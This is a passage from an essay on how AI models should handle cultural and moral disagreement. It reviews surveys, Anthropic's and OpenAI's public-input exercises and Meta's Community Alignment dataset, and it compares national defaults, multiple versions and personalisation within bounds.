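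This seems a better guide to a market of models than to a single conversation. The boy asked one chatbot one question, and it had to answer without a vote. Mouffe's view also requires some shared rules, because opponents who want to imprison each other are not treating each other as legitimate. She and Gabriel disagree about how much people can agree on, but both of their views require some minimum agreement.

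Companies often use human rights as that minimum. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls human safety and human rights "paramount". The company's policy on national versions bars any government from using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, regardless of local opinion.

Relativist critics have long objected that human rights themselves come from particular cultures. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration, the American Anthropological Association asked how the document could avoid expressing only Western values. At a 1993 meeting in Bangkok, Asian governments asked for human rights to take account of national history, culture and religion.

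These critics were right to worry about powerful countries passing off their customs as universal. But if they conclude that outsiders must always respect a culture's values, that is also a universal rule. They also have to say who speaks for the culture. In Bangkok, governments did the speaking, while many Asian activists defended universal rights. The anthropologists' association itself endorsed human rights in 1999.

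Companies face a harder problem because the Universal Declaration mentions neither homosexuality nor smacking. UN committees have since interpreted later treaties as covering both. In 1994 one committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy, and another holds that children have a right not to be smacked. Many governments reject the interpretation on homosexuality, and the United States never ratified the treaty on children's rights. A company that promises to respect human rights therefore still has to choose whose interpretation to follow. OpenAI's ban on persecution presumably stops its models from helping police find gay men, but it is much less clear whether it also requires them to answer the boy.

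### What people say they want

Researchers have asked people in many countries about AI and culture, but seldom whether a model should share their compatriots' opinions. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these surveys, which covered 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. The researchers, working for Google, asked respondents whether any aspects of their culture "should NEVER be represented in generative AI tools".

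The share who said yes, AI should stay out of some parts of culture, ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. Their examples included prayers, music, slavery and Hitler. The paper overstates this result by calling it a "significant global consensus". Yes was more common than no in only four countries (Cameroon, Italy, Japan and the UAE), and between 21% and 36% were unsure.

The samples are also less nationally representative than the paper says. Only 56 people took part in Cameroon, so its 43% has a margin of error of about 13 points. In the published age table, none of the Nigerians were over 34 and more than half of the Americans were under 25. The researchers weighted the answers to reflect each population, but weighting cannot recover the views of a missing age group. The survey was online, and people in India and Nigeria had to answer in English.

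The question's wording matters even more, because a Nigerian who doesn't want AI to depict prayers hasn't said whether it should share Nigerian views on divorce. One respondent in the UAE wanted AI never to represent the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments. A national version for the UAE might not have respected the culture that person had in mind.

A follow-up paper, *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), reused survey answers from nine of the 13 countries about which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" mattered most, and compared them with three models' descriptions of each country. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched residents' priorities less well the more a country differed culturally from the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend. Architecture and other physical places made up about 45% of what residents mentioned, and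 values, norms and beliefs only about 7%. These shares don't show that people care more about places than about values, because a question that mentions artifacts first naturally draws many answers about buildings.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026), a study of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, comes closer to moral questions. The researchers recruited more than 700 people, with at least 150 from each country. They selected people with long experience of the culture, based on signs such as nationality, language, length of residence and self-description. They sought a mix of ages, sexes and regions or ethnic groups but don't claim that the sample represents each nation exactly.

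Participants filled in standard values questionnaires and said which values should come first in specific situations, for example within a family. The questionnaires predicted these priorities only weakly, and the same person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A model trained to match a nation's survey averages might therefore give advice that people in that nation would reject.

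The study can't show how much the four cultures differ in general. Participants answered only questions they had first rated as important and distinctive to their culture, which excluded ordinary questions on which everyone agrees. The researchers also didn't ask whether people wanted AI to follow these priorities.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides the best evidence on that. It analysed 1,500 replies from 75 countries to a more open question. The respondents, all English-speaking online workers, wrote two to five sentences of instructions for how an AI should always behave. Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, the only request made by more than a quarter of them.

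About 18% of respondents objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence its users, and fewer than 1% wanted such an AI. Many of the objectors wanted an AI to "leave the decision to the human". This somewhat supports the idea that people want help with thinking rather than the majority's verdict, but it counts equally against a model that preaches liberal views. Respondents disagreed about what bias was. Some complained of a Western or "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one.

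These percentages show what came to mind first, not what people would choose if asked about each item. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still doesn't want lies. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the replies agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

### Rules from a thousand Americans

Surveys inform developers but don't oblige them to act. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried to go further by letting members of the public write the principles for a model.

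The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants had to have already read about and discussed generative AI, because people in earlier trials who hadn't done so submitted off-topic statements. They knew they were helping to pick rules for a chatbot. On the website Polis, they voted to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements, starting from 21 examples supplied by the organisers. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own.

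The participants submitted 1,127 statements. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, the Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which to remove. It took out duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that training couldn't meet, leaving 275.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied together the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed:

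consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement that 90% of each group supported would score 0.81. One that 95% of group A and 60% of group B supported would score 0.57. The cut-off was about 0.72, so 85% support in both groups was just enough. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the principles that Anthropic's staff had written.

This formula gives a small group as much weight as a large one, but only if the software recognises it as a group. Suppose 5% of participants are gay and they are spread evenly across the two groups the software recognises. A principle that every gay participant rejected and everyone else accepted would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

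Contested principles are left out. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups to make the final list. The model still has to answer questions that depend on this choice, and its answers will reflect whatever leaning it picked up elsewhere in training.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". A language model then picked which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these choices guided the training. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model in the same way on principles that Anthropic's staff had written. The two lists of principles overlapped by about half. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities, and included respect for human rights.

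The two models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. But on questions from American opinion polls, its answers were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the public's wish for impartiality.

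This exercise came closer to authorisation than a survey can, because participants knowingly voted on rules. But nobody had elected them to act for other Americans, and they had no power to make Anthropic use the result. Both models were for research. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on sources such as the UN declaration and Apple's terms of service, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a much longer text, *Claude's Constitution*, in which they credit Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers.

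### Rankings from 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and required all of them to be able to read English. Each person read between 5 and 20 requests that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not write rules or comment on the Model Spec directly.

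OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would have scored 50%. The figure may also overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because the model had already learned from data on human preferences and could have agreed with people for that reason instead.

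The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers, or in some trials a model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers were less willing to change the rules that users and developers can't override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

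The participants never saw the proposals OpenAI derived from their rankings, so they can't have authorised those proposals in any strong sense. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of the work. The exercise was more like consulting customers, which can still improve a product. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

### The answers nobody gets to choose

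In both exercises, the organisers influenced what people could choose between. Researchers at Meta found that this can matter a great deal when language models supply the options (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). They commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each population by age, sex, education and region.

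Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, out of a set of 60, and chose the best of four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values and a third was balanced. The fourth was the ordinary output of a Llama model. The main analysis scored each person between 0 and 1 on the two scales of The Economist's map, from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. In every country the scores centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions.

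The researchers put the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, and they "align with only 41%" of people's preferences. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both, so it isn't the share of the models' answers that people liked. If the lowest scores were 0.6 and 0.55, for example, someone who scored 0.9 and 0.3 would not be counted.

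That method counts people who are far more secular than any model as represented, which makes the models look more representative. But it may also understate how well they represent people, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer, and so ignores some occasions when people were happy with what a model already offers. The models were also less skewed in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some of them leaned towards tradition and security.

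A narrow range of answers limits what developers can learn from people's choices. Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to the same request in the usual way, each separately, and on average only 15% of these sets included a traditional answer. If all four answers are secular, a grieving user who would have liked a religious reply can't choose one, and the developer doesn't learn of that preference.

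Their remedy was to ask a model to write all four answers together and make them represent "diverse values". At least one of the four was then traditional 60% of the time, and at least one was security-minded 53% of the time, up from 30%. Models trained on choices between these more varied answers became better at adapting to each set of values.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Any developer may train on all of it, on one country's part or on none of it. Developers can use it to make models resemble more people, but participants can't control how developers use it, so they haven't authorised any particular model by taking part.

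### One default or several?

A developer who knows what people prefer still has to decide how to divide those people into groups. The main options would treat the boy and the mother quite differently.

| Arrangement | The boy asks whether something is wrong with him | The mother asks whether to smack her child |
|---|---|---|
| One national default that follows opinion | The model agrees with the majority that there is | It approves if most adults do |
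| Several versions within the country | He gets support if he can find the right version | She can pick a version that approves |
| A range of answers | He reads reassurance and condemnation side by side | She reads arguments for and against |
| Personal settings | The answer depends on who controls the account | She gets her own opinion back |

A single national default is the simplest option to build and the easiest to hold a government responsible for, but it gives minorities the least. Under OpenAI's policy, its own national versions may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts", and they must tell users when the law has required an omission. A chatbot that followed the Emirati monarchy's political line would be hard to reconcile with that policy. The policy helps less with the boy's question of whether something is wrong with him, because that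 is not only a matter of fact.

Several versions of a model would suit Mouffe's view better, since each could be open about its outlook. OpenAI has suggested that future work might define multiple defaults for different value systems. People would need to know that the other versions existed and be free to use them, and a 17-year-old on a school computer may not have that freedom. People might also choose versions that never challenge them.

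Offering a range of answers shows that people disagree. In about 10% of the replies that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied, people asked for diverse sources or viewpoints, though some wanted them only where there was no consensus. A range works well for someone writing an essay on smacking laws, but it would be cruel to give the boy a range that included reasons to despise himself.

Personal settings give individuals the most control. About 12% of the same respondents asked for some kind of customisation, and about 1% rejected it. Many of those in favour only wanted the model to behave differently at work and in storytelling, an example given in the question. Most people probably never change a default, so somebody still has to choose a good one. Settings also don't help people outside the conversation, such as the six-year-old.

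Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a compromise that other researchers call "personalisation within bounds", in which users choose freely within limits the community sets. A father could have a model explain his church's teaching sympathetically, but no setting would make it recommend beating his daughter. This arrangement seems the most promising because it leaves most of the boy's and the mother's choices to them and needs collective agreement only on the limits.

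Authorisation matters most for those limits, and so far companies have kept control of them. A parliament could change this by convening an assembly of randomly chosen citizens and requiring any model used in schools or public offices to respect the limits the assembly set. Courts could hear complaints from minorities, and a new assembly could revise the limits every few years. The people would then have decided something about the model, even if its answers on divorce didn't match average national opinion.
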